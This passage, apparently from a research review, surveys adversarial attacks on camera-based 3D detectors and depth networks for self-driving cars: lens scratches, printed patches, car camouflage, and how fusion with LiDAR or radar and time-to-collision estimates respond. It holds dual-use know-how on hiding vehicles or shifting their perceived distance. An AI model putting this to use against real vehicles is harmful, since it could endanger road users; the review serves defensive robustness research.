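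*LET-3D-AP* (2022), a proposal from researchers at Waymo, changes the overlap rule for this reason. It moves the predicted box along the line of sight to where it best matches the true box, if the error is within a set percentage of the distance, and then calculates the overlap. With a tolerance of 10%, a box for a car at 50 m can be up to 5 m too near or too far. At that tolerance, the best camera detectors could outscore popular LiDAR detectors, which beat them by a wide margin under the usual rule. So most of the gap came from boxes at the wrong distance rather than missed cars. A second version of the score deducts points in proportion to the distance error. An evaluation of depth attacks would need this version, because the first would not penalize an attack that moved every car by 9%.

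The usual rule makes one of the strongest attack results hard to interpret. *AdvMono3D* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a pixel attack on direct detectors that cycles through three steps, worsening first the 2D rectangle, then the 3D size, centre and heading, and then the distance. No pixel changes by more than 3 of 255 brightness levels. On KITTI's moderately difficult cars, the attack cut four detectors' scores from between 12% and 17% to between 0.7% and 1.4%. A standard attack that doesn't alternate between goals left them at 2% to 3%.

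Under attack, these detectors produced almost no boxes that met the 0.7 threshold, but a shift of 1 m would be enough to cause that. Li and colleagues don't report how far the boxes moved or how many cars disappeared. They also trained a detector on attacked images, with a noise-removal module that switches on at random so that an attacker can't know whether it will be active. This detector scored 8.0% under the attack and 14.9% on clean images. After training on the same attack, the four existing detectors scored between 4.8% and 6.0% under it, and DID-M3D's score on clean images fell from 17.1% to 13.2%. Training therefore recovered part of the loss, but the best score under attack was about half the clean score.

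### Scratched lenses on depth networks and detectors

He and colleagues measured the change in distance itself, which makes their results easier to relate to driving. They simulated scratches on the lens cover in 892 nuScenes frames, 507 taken during the day and 385 at night. For each target vehicle, they searched for one pair of straight scratches that would make it appear nearer and another that would make it appear farther. A real scratch cannot change between frames, so each pair had to work over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames.

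The researchers ran this search separately for three dense depth models (MonoDepth2, md4all and DCPI-Depth) and three direct detectors (FCOS3D, PGD and OVM3D). The table gives the change in signed relative error that the scratches caused, in percentage points. It also gives the target loss rate, which is the share of vehicles that the detector found in the clean image but missed under attack, averaged over the two directions.

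| Network | Nearer, day | Farther, day | Nearer, night | Farther, night | Lost, day | Lost, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −20.3 | +14.3 | −29.1 | +8.5 | – | – |
| md4all | −15.7 | +11.5 | −32.4 | +23.0 | – | – |
| DCPI-Depth | −9.3 | +5.0 | −8.8 | +35.9 | – | – |
| FCOS3D | −2.1 | +3.4 | −1.7 | +6.5 | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| PGD | −2.1 | +2.9 | −1.9 | +6.2 | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| OVM3D | −4.3 | +3.4 | −7.5 | +8.5 | 6.7% | 0.8% |

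For a car 20 m away, the largest shift is about 7.2 m in a depth map and about 1.7 m in a detector's box. A box shifted by 1.7 m would still fail KITTI's threshold, but it would meet two of the four nuScenes thresholds. Random scratches changed the detectors' distances by at most 1.3%, but they changed MonoDepth2's distances at night by an average of −7.8%. An ordinary worn lens cover might therefore change the distances in a depth map about as much as a carefully designed scratch changes a detector's.

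The detector's distance estimates shifted more on real cameras than in the simulation. He and colleagues engraved scratches on a cover in front of one camera, placed a second camera with a clean cover beside it, and pointed both at a stationary white SUV. OVM3D's distance estimate through the scratched cover differed from its estimate through the clean one by up to −10.7% by day and +16.9% at night. The night shift is twice the simulation's largest shift of 8.5%, so 8.5% is not an upper limit for detectors. With the headlights pointing straight at the camera, OVM3D lost the SUV in every frame through the scratched cover and in 6.1% of frames through the clean one. The researchers attribute this to glare that saturated the image around the SUV. With high beams, OVM3D lost the SUV through both covers.

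### Why the detectors' distances changed less

He and colleagues suggest that the streaks affect detectors less because detectors use features of the whole object and the typical size of its category, which limit the influence of a local disturbance. This fits how detectors obtain distance, since a streak across a car's bonnet might change the estimated depth of nearby pixels but leave the car's outline, and therefore its apparent size, mostly intact. But the team did not test this explanation directly, for example by removing the size information from a detector and repeating the attack.

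Their other results give it some support. Each network in the main test faced scratches optimised against it, so the weaker effect on detectors isn't simply due to scratches designed for a different kind of network. In a separate test on night-time frames, the researchers also applied each network's scratches to the other five. Scratches optimised for the detector FCOS3D changed its distance estimates by 3.8%, but those of the depth model DCPI-Depth by 15.6%. In seven of the nine such pairings of a detector's scratches with a depth model, the scratches changed the depth model's estimates more than those of the detector they were optimised for.

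Typical object sizes alone are a less convincing explanation. OVM3D relies on them explicitly, yet it had the largest shifts of the three detectors in most conditions. This does not rule out a protective effect from typical sizes, because OVM3D, unlike the other two, was trained without 3D labels.

Part of the gap could also come from how He and colleagues measured distance. For depth models, they averaged the depth over the target's whole rectangle, which includes some road and background. A large error on a minority of those pixels can shift the average but would hardly change the median. For detectors, they used the single distance the detector outputs, so no averaging over pixels was involved. The large shifts in the depth models therefore apply to systems that average, and a method less sensitive to outliers, such as the median, could narrow the gap.

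The search for scratch patterns may have been less effective on detectors. It tried 100 candidates per sequence, and doubling this number for MonoDepth2 increased the night-time shift towards the camera from −29.1% to −33.4%. The paper doesn't report the same check for a detector. A detector's output can also jump when a box appears or disappears, which makes the search harder.

The low loss rates need even more caution, because the search added a large penalty whenever a scratch made the detector lose the car. Its aim was to shift the car's predicted position, not to hide the car. A loss rate below 1% at night therefore shows that the search could shift cars without losing them, but not that it would be hard to make the detectors miss a car. The reported shifts also leave out lost vehicles, since a missing box has no distance. If the scratches that disturbed the detector most also made it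 lose the car, the average shift understates the disturbance.

The transfer test lacked that protection, because optimising a scratch for one detector included no penalty for making another detector miss the car.

| Scratches optimised for | Tested on | Largest change in distance | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same detector | The same detector | 3.6 to 6.5% | 0 to 1.4% |
| Another detector | A detector | 0.8 to 2.0% | 7.5 to 20.8% |
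| A depth model | A detector | 0.4 to 1.4% | 12.7 to 52.4% |

An attacker who doesn't know the detector therefore has little control over the distance it reports, but may still hide the car. The highest loss rate, 52%, came from scratches optimised for DCPI-Depth and applied to FCOS3D. In a pseudo-LiDAR pipeline, wrong depth estimates cause the detector to miss cars, as when Cheng and colleagues' patches made PointPillars miss over 90% of them. Here the detectors lost cars, but the distances of the cars they still detected barely changed, so the streaks probably interfered with recognising the car in the image. Measuring only the distance of detected cars would have revealed almost none of this effect.

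He and colleagues matched boxes mainly by their outlines in the image, so a box at twice the true distance could still count as a match if it covered the same pixels. Their loss rates are therefore closer to the share of cars that actually disappeared than rates based on 3D overlap would be.

### Detectors that work on a top-down grid

A bird's-eye-view detector uses a top-down grid, which makes it easy to combine several cameras. It can place image features (the patterns of numbers that a network computes from the image) on this grid in two ways, and only one uses an explicit depth estimate.

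BEVDet and BEVDepth estimate the depth at each image position and use it to choose which grid cells receive that position's features. This resembles pseudo-LiDAR, but the grid holds learned features instead of bare points. Wrong depth estimates put a car's features in the wrong cells, and uneven estimates spread them along the line of sight. Unlike BEVDet, BEVDepth is trained to match its depth estimates to laser measurements.

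BEVFormer works in the opposite direction, from the grid to the images. It calculates where each grid location would appear in the camera images and collects the features from there. DETR3D does much the same for a list of candidate objects instead of a grid. Neither has a depth map to corrupt, but depth is still ambiguous in a single image. Locations at 20 m and 30 m on the same viewing ray appear at the same pixel and receive the same image features, so the network still has to infer from a car's appearance which location the car occupies.

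Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, compared both kinds with direct detectors. They knew the full details of each network they attacked. Some attacks altered the whole image by at most 5 of 255 brightness levels, using 1 to 50 rounds of optimisation. Others placed a patch at the centre of each object, scaled to between 0.1 and 0.4 of the object's size in the image. Each attack aimed either to change the predicted class or to make the predicted position, heading and speed wrong.

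They used the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines average precision with the errors in position, size, heading and speed. The table shows their results for detectors with similar scores on unattacked images, averaged over all strengths of each attack.

| Detector | Type | Clean | Position attack, whole image | Position attack, patch | Class attack, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
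| FCOS3D | Direct | 0.395 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| PGD | Direct | 0.409 | 0.111 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| BEVDet | Grid, explicit depth | 0.386 | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.112 |
| BEVDepth | Grid, explicit depth | 0.417 | 0.169 | 0.175 | 0.144 |
| DETR3D | No explicit depth | 0.434 | 0.187 | 0.218 | 0.192 |

Under the position attack on the whole image, BEVDepth scored 53% higher than PGD, and Xie and colleagues conclude that bird's-eye-view detectors resist position attacks better. With patches, which are closer to what an attacker could print, BEVDepth scored only 8% higher than PGD, and BEVDet scored slightly lower than PGD. Under class attacks on the whole image, both direct detectors scored higher than BEVDet and BEVDepth. Even the higher-scoring detectors lost about half or more of their clean score in every column.

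More accurate depth estimates seem to make detectors more robust. BEVDepth and BEVDet differ only in how they estimate depth. Averaged over the attacks, BEVDepth scored 39.6% higher than BEVDet in versions with a smaller image network, and about 21% higher in the larger versions in the table. DETR3D was the most robust detector, which suggests that a detector can do well without an explicit depth estimate. But PETR, which also has no explicit depth estimate, scored only 0.117 to 0.132 under the position attack on the whole image, not much better than the direct detectors, so leaving out the estimate doesn't guarantee robustness.

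The researchers ran the attacks on nuScenes-mini, a sample of only ten scenes, so small differences between detectors may not hold on a larger sample. The position attack also targeted heading and speed, and the score includes errors in both, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the distance was wrong.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*. They found that bird's-eye-view detectors are more robust to ordinary image problems such as blur, but less robust to attacks. A patch covering 5% of each object's rectangle, optimised anew for every frame, cut BEVDepth's score from 0.404 to 0.091 and FCOS3D's from 0.377 to 0.162. They traced the weakness to the bird's-eye-view grid. An attack changed the image features of BEVFormer and DETR3D by almost the same amount,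 but in BEVFormer it also activated empty parts of the grid, where the detector then reported objects that did not exist.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each team attacked and how they labelled the detectors. Zhu and colleagues attacked the detector's whole training objective, which includes each object's class and position. Their result agrees with Xie and colleagues' class attacks, in which the grid detectors also did worse. Xie and colleagues' separate position attack is more relevant to the effects of wrong depth, but the grid detectors did only modestly better under it. Xie and colleagues also count DETR3D as a bird's-eye-view detector, while Zhu and colleagues do not. Both teams found it comparatively robust, so each could use it to support its own conclusion.

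In a test closer to a real printed patch, Zhu and colleagues fixed patches to objects in 3D and kept the pattern the same through a whole scene, so that it changed shape naturally as the cameras moved. With the larger of two patch sizes, the two detectors that don't estimate depth scored highest (BEVFormer 0.290, DETR3D 0.232), followed by FCOS3D (0.153) and the two that place features by estimated depth (BEVDepth 0.087, BEVDet 0.059). This suggests that whether a detector uses explicit depth matters more than whether it uses a grid. The comparison isn't clean, though, because BEVFormer also uses information from earlier frames, which Zhu and colleagues believe made it harder to find one pattern that works throughout a scene.

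Later results partly agree. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested 33 models under natural problems such as bad weather and sensor faults, and found that placing features without a depth estimate and using longer frame histories both improved robustness. Those problems weren't designed to fool a network, so the result is weak evidence about attacks. *SABER* (2025) summarises the early attack studies as showing that bird's-eye-view features and multi-frame input generally help. That summary fits the results of Xie and colleagues' position attacks better than it fits Zhu and colleagues' results.

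Earlier frames help only if the attack has not affected them. When Xie and colleagues attacked the current frame and left the previous one clean, BEVDepth's average score was higher with history (0.214) than without it (0.149). When they attacked every frame, BEVFormer scored slightly lower with history (0.145) than without it (0.159). Attacking every frame is more realistic, because a patch on a car or a scratch on a lens cover persists from one frame to the next.

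The most recent attack on these detectors tries to erase a car rather than change its apparent distance. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a pattern that covers the whole body of a car. The researchers rendered each simulated scene with and without the car, and adjusted the pattern until the grid features around the car resembled those from the scene without it. In simulation, the camouflage lowered detection scores more than six earlier attack patterns did, although most of those were designed against 2D detectors and the researchers did not adapt them to the new setting. They calculated average precision by matching detections to cars on centre distance, so part of the drop could in principle come from cars that the detector found but put in the wrong place.

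Lyu and colleagues also printed the pattern, applied it to a full-size Audi and tested it on detectors they had not optimised it for. The attack success rate averaged 51%. They counted a success when the detector found the car with its normal paint but not with the camouflage. A detection required an overlap of at least 0.5. If they measured that overlap in 3D, a 4 m car would count as hidden when its predicted box shifted by more than 1.33 m along its length, even though the planner would still receive the box.

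## Can an image detector or a second sensor correct a wrong depth?

When Cheng and colleagues' patch made PointPillars miss a car, the car was still visible in the colour image. A system with a 2D detector could therefore still find the car, but it would take the distance from the part of the attacked depth map inside the detector's rectangle. To correct that distance, the system has to use pixels that the attack did not change or get the distance from another source.

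### Reading one distance from many pixels

Engineers use several methods to reduce the depths in a rectangle to one distance. *Absolute distance prediction based on deep learning object detection and monocular depth* (2021) pairs the detector YOLOv5 with a depth network and takes the median depth of all the pixels in the rectangle. *An intelligent modular real-time vision-based system for environment perception* (2023) removes the background and averages the remaining depths. *Disparity Image Segmentation For ADAS* (2018), a driver-assistance design that uses stereo depth, takes the nearest point because the closest distance matters most.

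These choices differ in how many pixels an attacker has to change. The table assumes that the rectangle contains only the car's flat rear and that every unchanged pixel has the correct depth.

| Distance taken from | Pixels to push away to make the car seem farther | Pixels to pull closer to make it seem nearer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Any | Any |
| Median | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| 20th percentile, counting from the nearest | More than 80% | More than 20% |
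| Nearest pixel | All | One |
| Depth where the tyres meet the road | Those at the tyres | Those at the tyres |

A low percentile therefore protects against late braking, but it makes false braking easier to cause. Ordinary obstructions can also make its distance estimate too short. In *Deep in the Jungle* (2026), a study that estimates the distance of chimpanzees from wildlife cameras, foliage partly hid an animal 6.5 m away. The percentile of the depths inside the rectangle gave 4.40 m, because the leaves were closer. Using only the pixels inside the animal's outline gave 6.96 m, but outlines don't remove the errors that a patch causes.

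Removing outliers before averaging may not help much either. In the earlier example of a car at 20 m with 40% of its pixels moved to 50 m, the mean is 32 m and the standard deviation is 14.7 m, so the displaced pixels are only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean. A filter that discards values more than two standard deviations from the mean would keep all of them.

### When the median hides the error

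The median depth is a sensible default for ordinary errors. *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, uses it to limit the effect of isolated wrong pixels and of background pixels at an object's edge. A patch can shift the depth estimates of a large block of pixels, and the median then depends on whether that block covers more than half of the car.

Cheng and colleagues measured this share for four patch designs on a car 7 m away. They optimised each patch to disturb either its own area or the whole car, and either fixed its position or let the optimisation choose it. The last two columns below are calculated from their results, assuming a clean estimate of 7 m.

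| Patch optimised to disturb | Position | Mean error | Pixels wrong by 10 m or more | Mean distance, at most | Median distance, if the other pixels are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own area | Optimised | 6.38 m | 16% | 13.4 m | 7 m |
| Its own area | Fixed | 8.47 m | 23% | 15.5 m | 7 m |
| The whole car | Fixed | 14.95 m | 52% | 22.0 m | 17 m or more |
| The whole car | Optimised | 16.84 m | 65% | 23.8 m | 17 m or more |

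An error of 10 m on a car at 7 m must make the car seem farther away, since a depth can't be negative. If more than half the pixels are wrong by that much, the median is at least 17 m. With 16% or 23% wrong, the median could stay at 7 m while the mean roughly doubled. A system that used the median would then brake normally, even though the depth map had a large average error.

The 52% design is close to the limit and the shares are averages, so the median could be right in some scenes and wrong in others. Background inside the rectangle also lowers the limit. If a tenth of the rectangle shows scenery behind the car, the attacker needs to displace only about 44% of the car's pixels.

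The 7 m medians also hold only if the remaining pixels are correct, and they often aren't. In Cheng and colleagues' supplement, one heavily camouflaged patch caused a mean error of 1.44 m, although only 0.3% of the pixels were wrong by 10 m or more. Even if each of those pixels had been wrong by 90 m, they would have added less than 0.3 m to the mean, so most of the error came from shifts below the 10 m threshold across the car.

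With their standard camouflage, the same test gave a mean error of 7.69 m, with 24.6% of pixels over the threshold. Suppose those pixels were wrong by 20 m on average. The rest of the car would then have an average error of about 3.7 m. If that error was the same across those pixels and made the car seem farther away, the median depth would be 10.7 m instead of 7 m. The median can therefore be about 50% too far when only a quarter of the pixels are over the threshold. For the road test with the BMW X1, the researchers give only the mean error, so the median can't be determined.

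A system could also change how it chooses an object's depth when the depths inside the rectangle vary widely. *PanoEnv* (2026), which generates questions about distances in panoramic scenes, normally uses the median. When the middle half of an object's depths spans more than 15% of the median (with a fixed minimum for close objects), it switches to the 20th percentile. The rule is meant for thick or partly hidden objects, but it could also help against the strongest patch in the table, which displaces 65% of the pixels by at least 10 m. That spread would trigger the switch, and the 20th percentile would fall among the other 35%. The rule would not help against an attack that shifted all of the car's depths equally.

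### Distances that don't come from the depth map

The system can estimate distance from the rectangle without using the depth map. The rectangle's bottom edge is roughly where the tyres meet the road, so the ground-contact formula, Z = fY / y, applies. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.2 m above the road, the tyres of a car at 7 m are 171 pixels below the horizon. At 24 m, the average distance that the strongest patch produced, they would be only 50 pixels below it. Camera tilt can't explain a difference that large, because a 4-pixel shift in the horizon changes the 7 m estimate by only about 0.2 m.

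Cheng and colleagues placed smaller cars higher in their test images, following the geometry of a flat road, so the car's size and position were both consistent with a distance of 7 m. A simple comparison of these cues with the estimated depth could have exposed the error.

The ground-contact check becomes less precise with distance. At 35 m, the same 4-pixel shift can put the estimate anywhere from 31 to 40 m, which could hide an error of several metres. In the simulated tests, the patch caused an error of more than 3 m at every distance from 7 to 35 m. The errors were largest at close range, where the check would work best but the car has the least time to brake.

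Licence plates offer another reference because their characters have a standard height. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) uses that height to calculate the plate's distance, then scales a depth map so that its median depth over the plate matches that distance. If a patch doubled the plate's estimated depth, the correction would halve it. But if the system applied the same factor to the whole scene, an unaffected car at 30 m would appear at 15 m.

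A later version, *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026), combines character height, the spacing of the plate's mounting holes and the output of a depth network, and gives less weight to any measurement that looks corrupted. It reports an error below 0.13 m in normal use. An attacker could still fit a plate with smaller characters, which would make the car seem farther away.

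### A car can be detected and still be in the wrong place

All of these methods need the image detector to find the car, so they could fail if an attack on depth also disrupts detection. Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025), in *BiTAA*, tested for this effect with three depth networks and three 2D detectors. They altered a 3D model of a vehicle and rendered it from several viewpoints. Changes optimised only against a depth network lowered the detectors' average precision by a mean of 5.6%, and changes optimised only against a detector raised the depth networks' error by 17.1%.

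Depth attacks left most detections intact. In eight of the nine pairings of a depth network with a detector, the detection score fell by less than 9%. In the ninth, an attack on the depth network DPT-Large lowered the score of SSD, an older detector, by 19%. A system that combines a detector with a depth map could therefore detect a car with high confidence but place it at the wrong distance. This error may be harder to notice than a missing car, because the output looks normal.

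The two averages are relative changes in different quantities, so they do not show that detection attacks do three times as much harm to the other task. In the paper's main comparison, the depth networks' average error on clean images was 18.8% of the true distance. A 17.1% increase would raise that error to about 22%, which adds about 0.6 m for a car at 20 m.

Some results in the same comparison suggest the opposite. Five earlier attacks on detectors changed the depth error by less than 1%, while three earlier attacks on depth lowered the detection score by 10 to 30%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how these results fit with their averages. The evidence supports the claim that a depth attack can leave a car detectable, but it doesn't establish which kind of attack generally affects the other task more.

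They also optimised one pattern against both tasks. This joint attack lowered the detection score from 74.68% to 15.03% according to the introduction and the main results table, but to 6.05% according to the discussion of that table. The higher figure is probably correct, since a later table gives 15.35% for the full method. Either figure would mean that the detectors missed most of the vehicles.

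The depth changes were small by comparison. The joint attack raised the average depth error from 18.8% to 19.9%. In a separate test of how precisely they could control the shift, the researchers achieved the shifts they targeted, up to about 10% in either direction. A 10% shift would make a car 20 m away appear to be about 18 or 22 m away. The researchers did not try larger shifts, so the maximum may be higher.

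Cheng and colleagues had already warned that a car could be detected in the wrong place. As a defence, they suggested giving the 3D detector the colour image as well as the point cloud, but the image contains no measured depth to replace the wrong estimate.

### What LiDAR and radar add

LiDAR and radar measure distance directly, and a printed pattern made for a camera has little effect on either. A second camera offers less protection, since a texture can also fool stereo depth. How the system combines the LiDAR or radar distance with the camera image determines whether that distance affects braking.

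A system can detect objects separately from each sensor's data and merge the results afterwards. If the camera puts a car at 24 m and the LiDAR puts it at 7 m, the system has both results and can act on the nearer one. The outcome depends on how much weight each sensor gets. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, note that Baidu's Apollo and the open-source system Autoware merge results this way, and they attribute the success of earlier LiDAR attacks on Apollo to its heavier weighting of LiDAR. That weighting should help against an attack on the camera.

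Other designs, such as Frustum PointNet with real laser scans, fit a 3D box to the laser points that fall within the image detector's rectangle. These designs don't use a depth map, so a wrong one can't affect the distance to the box. But if an attack hides the car from the image detector, the system never examines the laser points that would have revealed it.

Some designs turn image pixels into extra 3D points and add them to the laser scan. Cheng and colleagues describe these points as the weakest link, since an attack on the image corrupts them directly. The combined point cloud may then show a car at its true distance of 7 m and a distorted copy of it farther away.

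The most accurate recent detectors combine the sensors inside the network, before anything has produced a box. In a simplified version, each combined feature is a weighted sum

c = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + v₁b₁ + v₂b₂

where the a values come from the image, the b values from the LiDAR, and the w and v values are weights that the network has learned. If an attack changes a₁ by Δ, the combined feature changes by w₁Δ. The LiDAR values are still correct, but nothing makes them cancel the error.

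### How a camera attack can hide a car that LiDAR has measured

Cheng and colleagues tested six detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR, without altering the LiDAR data. For each detector, they optimised a 1 m by 1 m patch, about a ninth of a vehicle's rear, to lower the detector's confidence in that vehicle. They counted an object as detected if the confidence was at least 0.3. The table also lists each detector's published average precision with LiDAR alone and with both sensors, where available.

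| Detector | Confidence, clean | Confidence, patched | Precision, LiDAR only | Precision, both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.655 | 0.689 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.699 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.609 | 0.654 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | – | – |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.576 | 0.664 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.649 | 0.679 |
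| Average of the six | 0.728 | 0.156 | – | – |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | – | – |

The average confidence fell below the threshold for all six, although the LiDAR was still measuring the vehicle correctly. LiDAR reduced the damage only slightly, with an average loss of 79% compared with 90% for BEVFormer. The cameras had added less than one percentage point to DeepInteraction's precision, yet an attack through them still hid the vehicle.

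The researchers also put a 2 m by 2.5 m patch on the road, 7 m ahead of a stationary car. Average precision for surrounding objects fell from 0.824 to 0.353 with BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.886 to 0.553 with BEVFusion-MIT. The patch did not affect the other four detectors. Both vulnerable detectors process images with a Swin Transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet50, which processes images more locally, the detector was sensitive mainly to the objects instead of the road. This suggests the choice of image network explains much of the difference between the detectors.

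Smaller patches lose more of their effect with distance. In a simulator, the 1 m patch cut DeepInteraction's confidence by 90% at 5 m and by 78% at 15 m. A patch half as wide and half as tall cut it by 79% at 5 m but only 4% at 15 m. With a small patch, the system might therefore detect a car from a distance but miss it close up.

These results are strong evidence that LiDAR does not automatically protect a detector, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The team had full knowledge of each network, and they optimised and tested the vehicle patch on different halves of the same drive. For a real-world check, they photographed three people beside a printed road patch and inserted the photographs into 30 recorded frames, keeping the original laser scans. The detector's average confidence in the people fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The team attacked detection and did not measure distance, so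 the experiment doesn't show whether a wrong camera depth can move a box that LiDAR has placed.

### Why correct radar readings may not restore the distance

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that. It tests three networks that estimate depth from a camera and radar together. The first test disturbed only the camera image, and the second disturbed only the radar data. The table shows the mean depth error with a distorting lens at its strongest setting, and with radar distances wrong by 200%. Two of the networks have slightly different errors on clean data in the two tests.

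| Network | Camera through the lens | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|
| RC-PDA | 0.83 → 1.75 m | 0.88 → 1.07 m |
| Cam&mmWave | 2.04 → 7.74 m | 2.04 → 2.31 m |
| DORN with radar | 2.38 → 4.20 m | 2.26 → 2.64 m |

The lens increased the error by 76 to 280%, even though every radar reading was correct. Large errors in the radar readings raised it by only 13 to 21%. Strong blur was worse for Cam&mmWave, whose error reached 10.5 m. So the networks relied mostly on the camera for depth, even when the radar was the better source.

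Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the networks handle radar. Radar returns far fewer points than an image has pixels, and many of them are noisy, so the networks discard or downweight points that don't fit the image. This keeps out false radar readings when the camera is right, but it can remove correct ones when the camera is wrong. For example, if a network accepts only radar points within 5 m of the camera's estimate, and an attack changes that estimate for a car from 20 m to 30 m, the network rejects the radar's correct reading of 20 m.

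The team also tested two camera-radar object detectors. Under the lens attack, average precision fell from 0.473 to 0.366 for CRN and from 0.363 to 0.270 for RADIANT. The disturbances covered the whole image and were not optimised against any network. The depth errors are averages over the scene. A patch on one car would leave the rest of the image intact, so its effect on that car's fused distance could be larger or smaller than those averages.

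They propose checking the camera's distance against the second sensor's before combining them: divide the difference by the sum of their uncertainties. If the camera gives 24 m with an uncertainty of 1 m and the radar gives 7 m with an uncertainty of 0.2 m, the result is about 14, a clear warning. The result would not show which sensor was wrong, and an attacked depth network can report low uncertainty for a wrong depth. They have not tested the proposal. For emergency braking, a simpler safeguard is a separate sensor that can trigger the brakes without confirmation from the camera.

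Attackers have also begun to design objects that mislead both cameras and LiDAR. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) generates 3D objects using only the confidence scores of camera and camera-LiDAR detectors, and reports that they work across different perception systems. *AdvMTO* (2026) optimises objects against the cameras and LiDAR of BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, including the earlier laser scans these detectors use. An object's shape changes the laser measurements, which a printed patch can't do. But the attacker has to build and place the object, and an object that misleads a detector doesn't necessarily change the measured distance of an ordinary car.

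## When does a wrong distance also give a wrong closing speed and time to collision?

A car 20 m ahead poses little danger if it is travelling at the same speed as the car behind it. If the distance between them is shrinking at 10 m/s, they will crash in two seconds. Driving systems therefore also estimate the closing speed, which is the rate at which the distance shrinks, and the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. A wrong distance can leave either of them correct, depending on how the error changes as the car gets closer.

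### Speed from two distances

A camera does not measure speed directly, so the software calculates it from the change in distance between frames:

v = (Z₁ − Z₂) / Δt

The closing speed is (Z₁ − Z₂) / Δt, where Z₁ is the earlier range, Z₂ is the later one and Δt is the time between them. The time to collision is Z₂ divided by the closing speed. If the range falls from 21 m to 20 m in 0.1 s, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the time to collision is 20 / 10 = 2.0 s. *Vision-Based Collision Warning Systems with Deep Learning*, a review, describes this calculation as typical of systems that warn the driver when the time to collision falls below a threshold.

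Dividing by an interval as short as 0.1 s magnifies small distance errors. If the first distance is 0.3 m too long and the second 0.3 m too short, the range seems to shrink by 1.6 m instead of 1 m, and the estimated closing speed is 16 m/s instead of 10 m/s. If the distance errors are random and independent with a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the closing speed is √2 × σ / Δt, or 4.2 m/s in this example if σ is 0.3 m.

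Even without an attack, the mean depth error in Cheng and colleagues' road test was 0.64 m, and the frames were 0.2 s apart. If the estimated distance were 0.64 m too long in one frame and 0.64 m too short in the next, the calculated closing speed would be 6.4 m/s too high. Errors in neighbouring frames are probably more alike than that, and the part they share cancels when one distance is subtracted from the other.

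A longer interval reduces the noise but makes the speed estimate out of date. Over 0.5 s, the random error in the example falls from 4.2 to 0.85 m/s. But if the car ahead is braking at 5 m/s², the average closing speed over that half second is 1.25 m/s lower than the current one. Tracking filters balance these two errors by combining many frames.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose that an attack multiplies every distance by a constant factor a. The difference between two distances grows by the same factor, so the closing speed becomes av. The factor then cancels in the time to collision:

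aZ / (av) = Z / v

If the attack adds a constant offset of b metres instead, the offset disappears when the software subtracts one distance from the other. The closing speed is correct, but the time to collision is wrong by b / v:

(Z + b) / v = Z / v + b / v

An error that changes during the approach can make both wrong. Let e be the current error in metres, and let g be the number of metres it grows for every metre the car comes closer. The estimated range then shrinks by only 1 − g metres for each real metre, so the closing speed is v(1 − g) and the time to collision is

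(Z + e) / (v(1 − g))

If g is above 1, the car seems to be moving away. The table compares these four errors for a car that is 20 m away and closing at 10 m/s. Each error makes the system estimate the distance as 26 m.

| Error | Estimated closing speed | Estimated time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m/s | 2.0 s |
| Constant factor of 1.3 | 13 m/s | 2.0 s |
| Constant offset of 6 m | 10 m/s | 2.6 s |
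| 6 m, growing by 0.4 m per metre of approach | 6 m/s | 4.3 s |
| 6 m, shrinking by 0.5 m per metre of approach | 15 m/s | 1.7 s |

The last row shows that a system can overestimate the distance and still underestimate the time to collision. The percentage error explains why. If r is the relative error (0.3 in all four cases) and r′ is its increase per second, then

1 / estimated time = 1 / true time − r′ / (1 + r)

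The time to collision is correct when the percentage error in distance stays constant as the car approaches the obstacle, too long when the error rises and too short when it falls. For example, a constant overestimate of 6 m is a 30% error at 20 m but a 60% error at 10 m, so the time to collision is too long.

The extra time from an offset also depends on the closing speed. An offset of 6 m adds 0.6 s at 10 m/s and 3 s at 2 m/s. The error remains until impact, when the system still reads 6 m. A delay of this size could matter, because a 1992 Daimler-Benz study, cited in Stein and colleagues' patent application, estimated that an extra half second of warning could prevent about 60% of rear-end collisions.

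Some ordinary errors multiply the distance by a nearly constant factor. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* estimates distance from the height of licence plate characters, which varies between US states. Assuming the wrong height can cause a distance error of up to about 12%, but the percentage is the same in every frame, so the time to collision remains correct.

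### When the speed comes from the speedometer

If the obstacle is standing still, the closing speed equals the car's own speed, and the software can take it from the speedometer. A constant factor then no longer cancels out of the time to collision, because it affects only the range. In the example, the factor of 1.3 and the offset of 6 m both give 26 / 10 = 2.6 s. But using the correct speed reduces the effect of the growing error, which now gives 2.6 s instead of 4.3 s.

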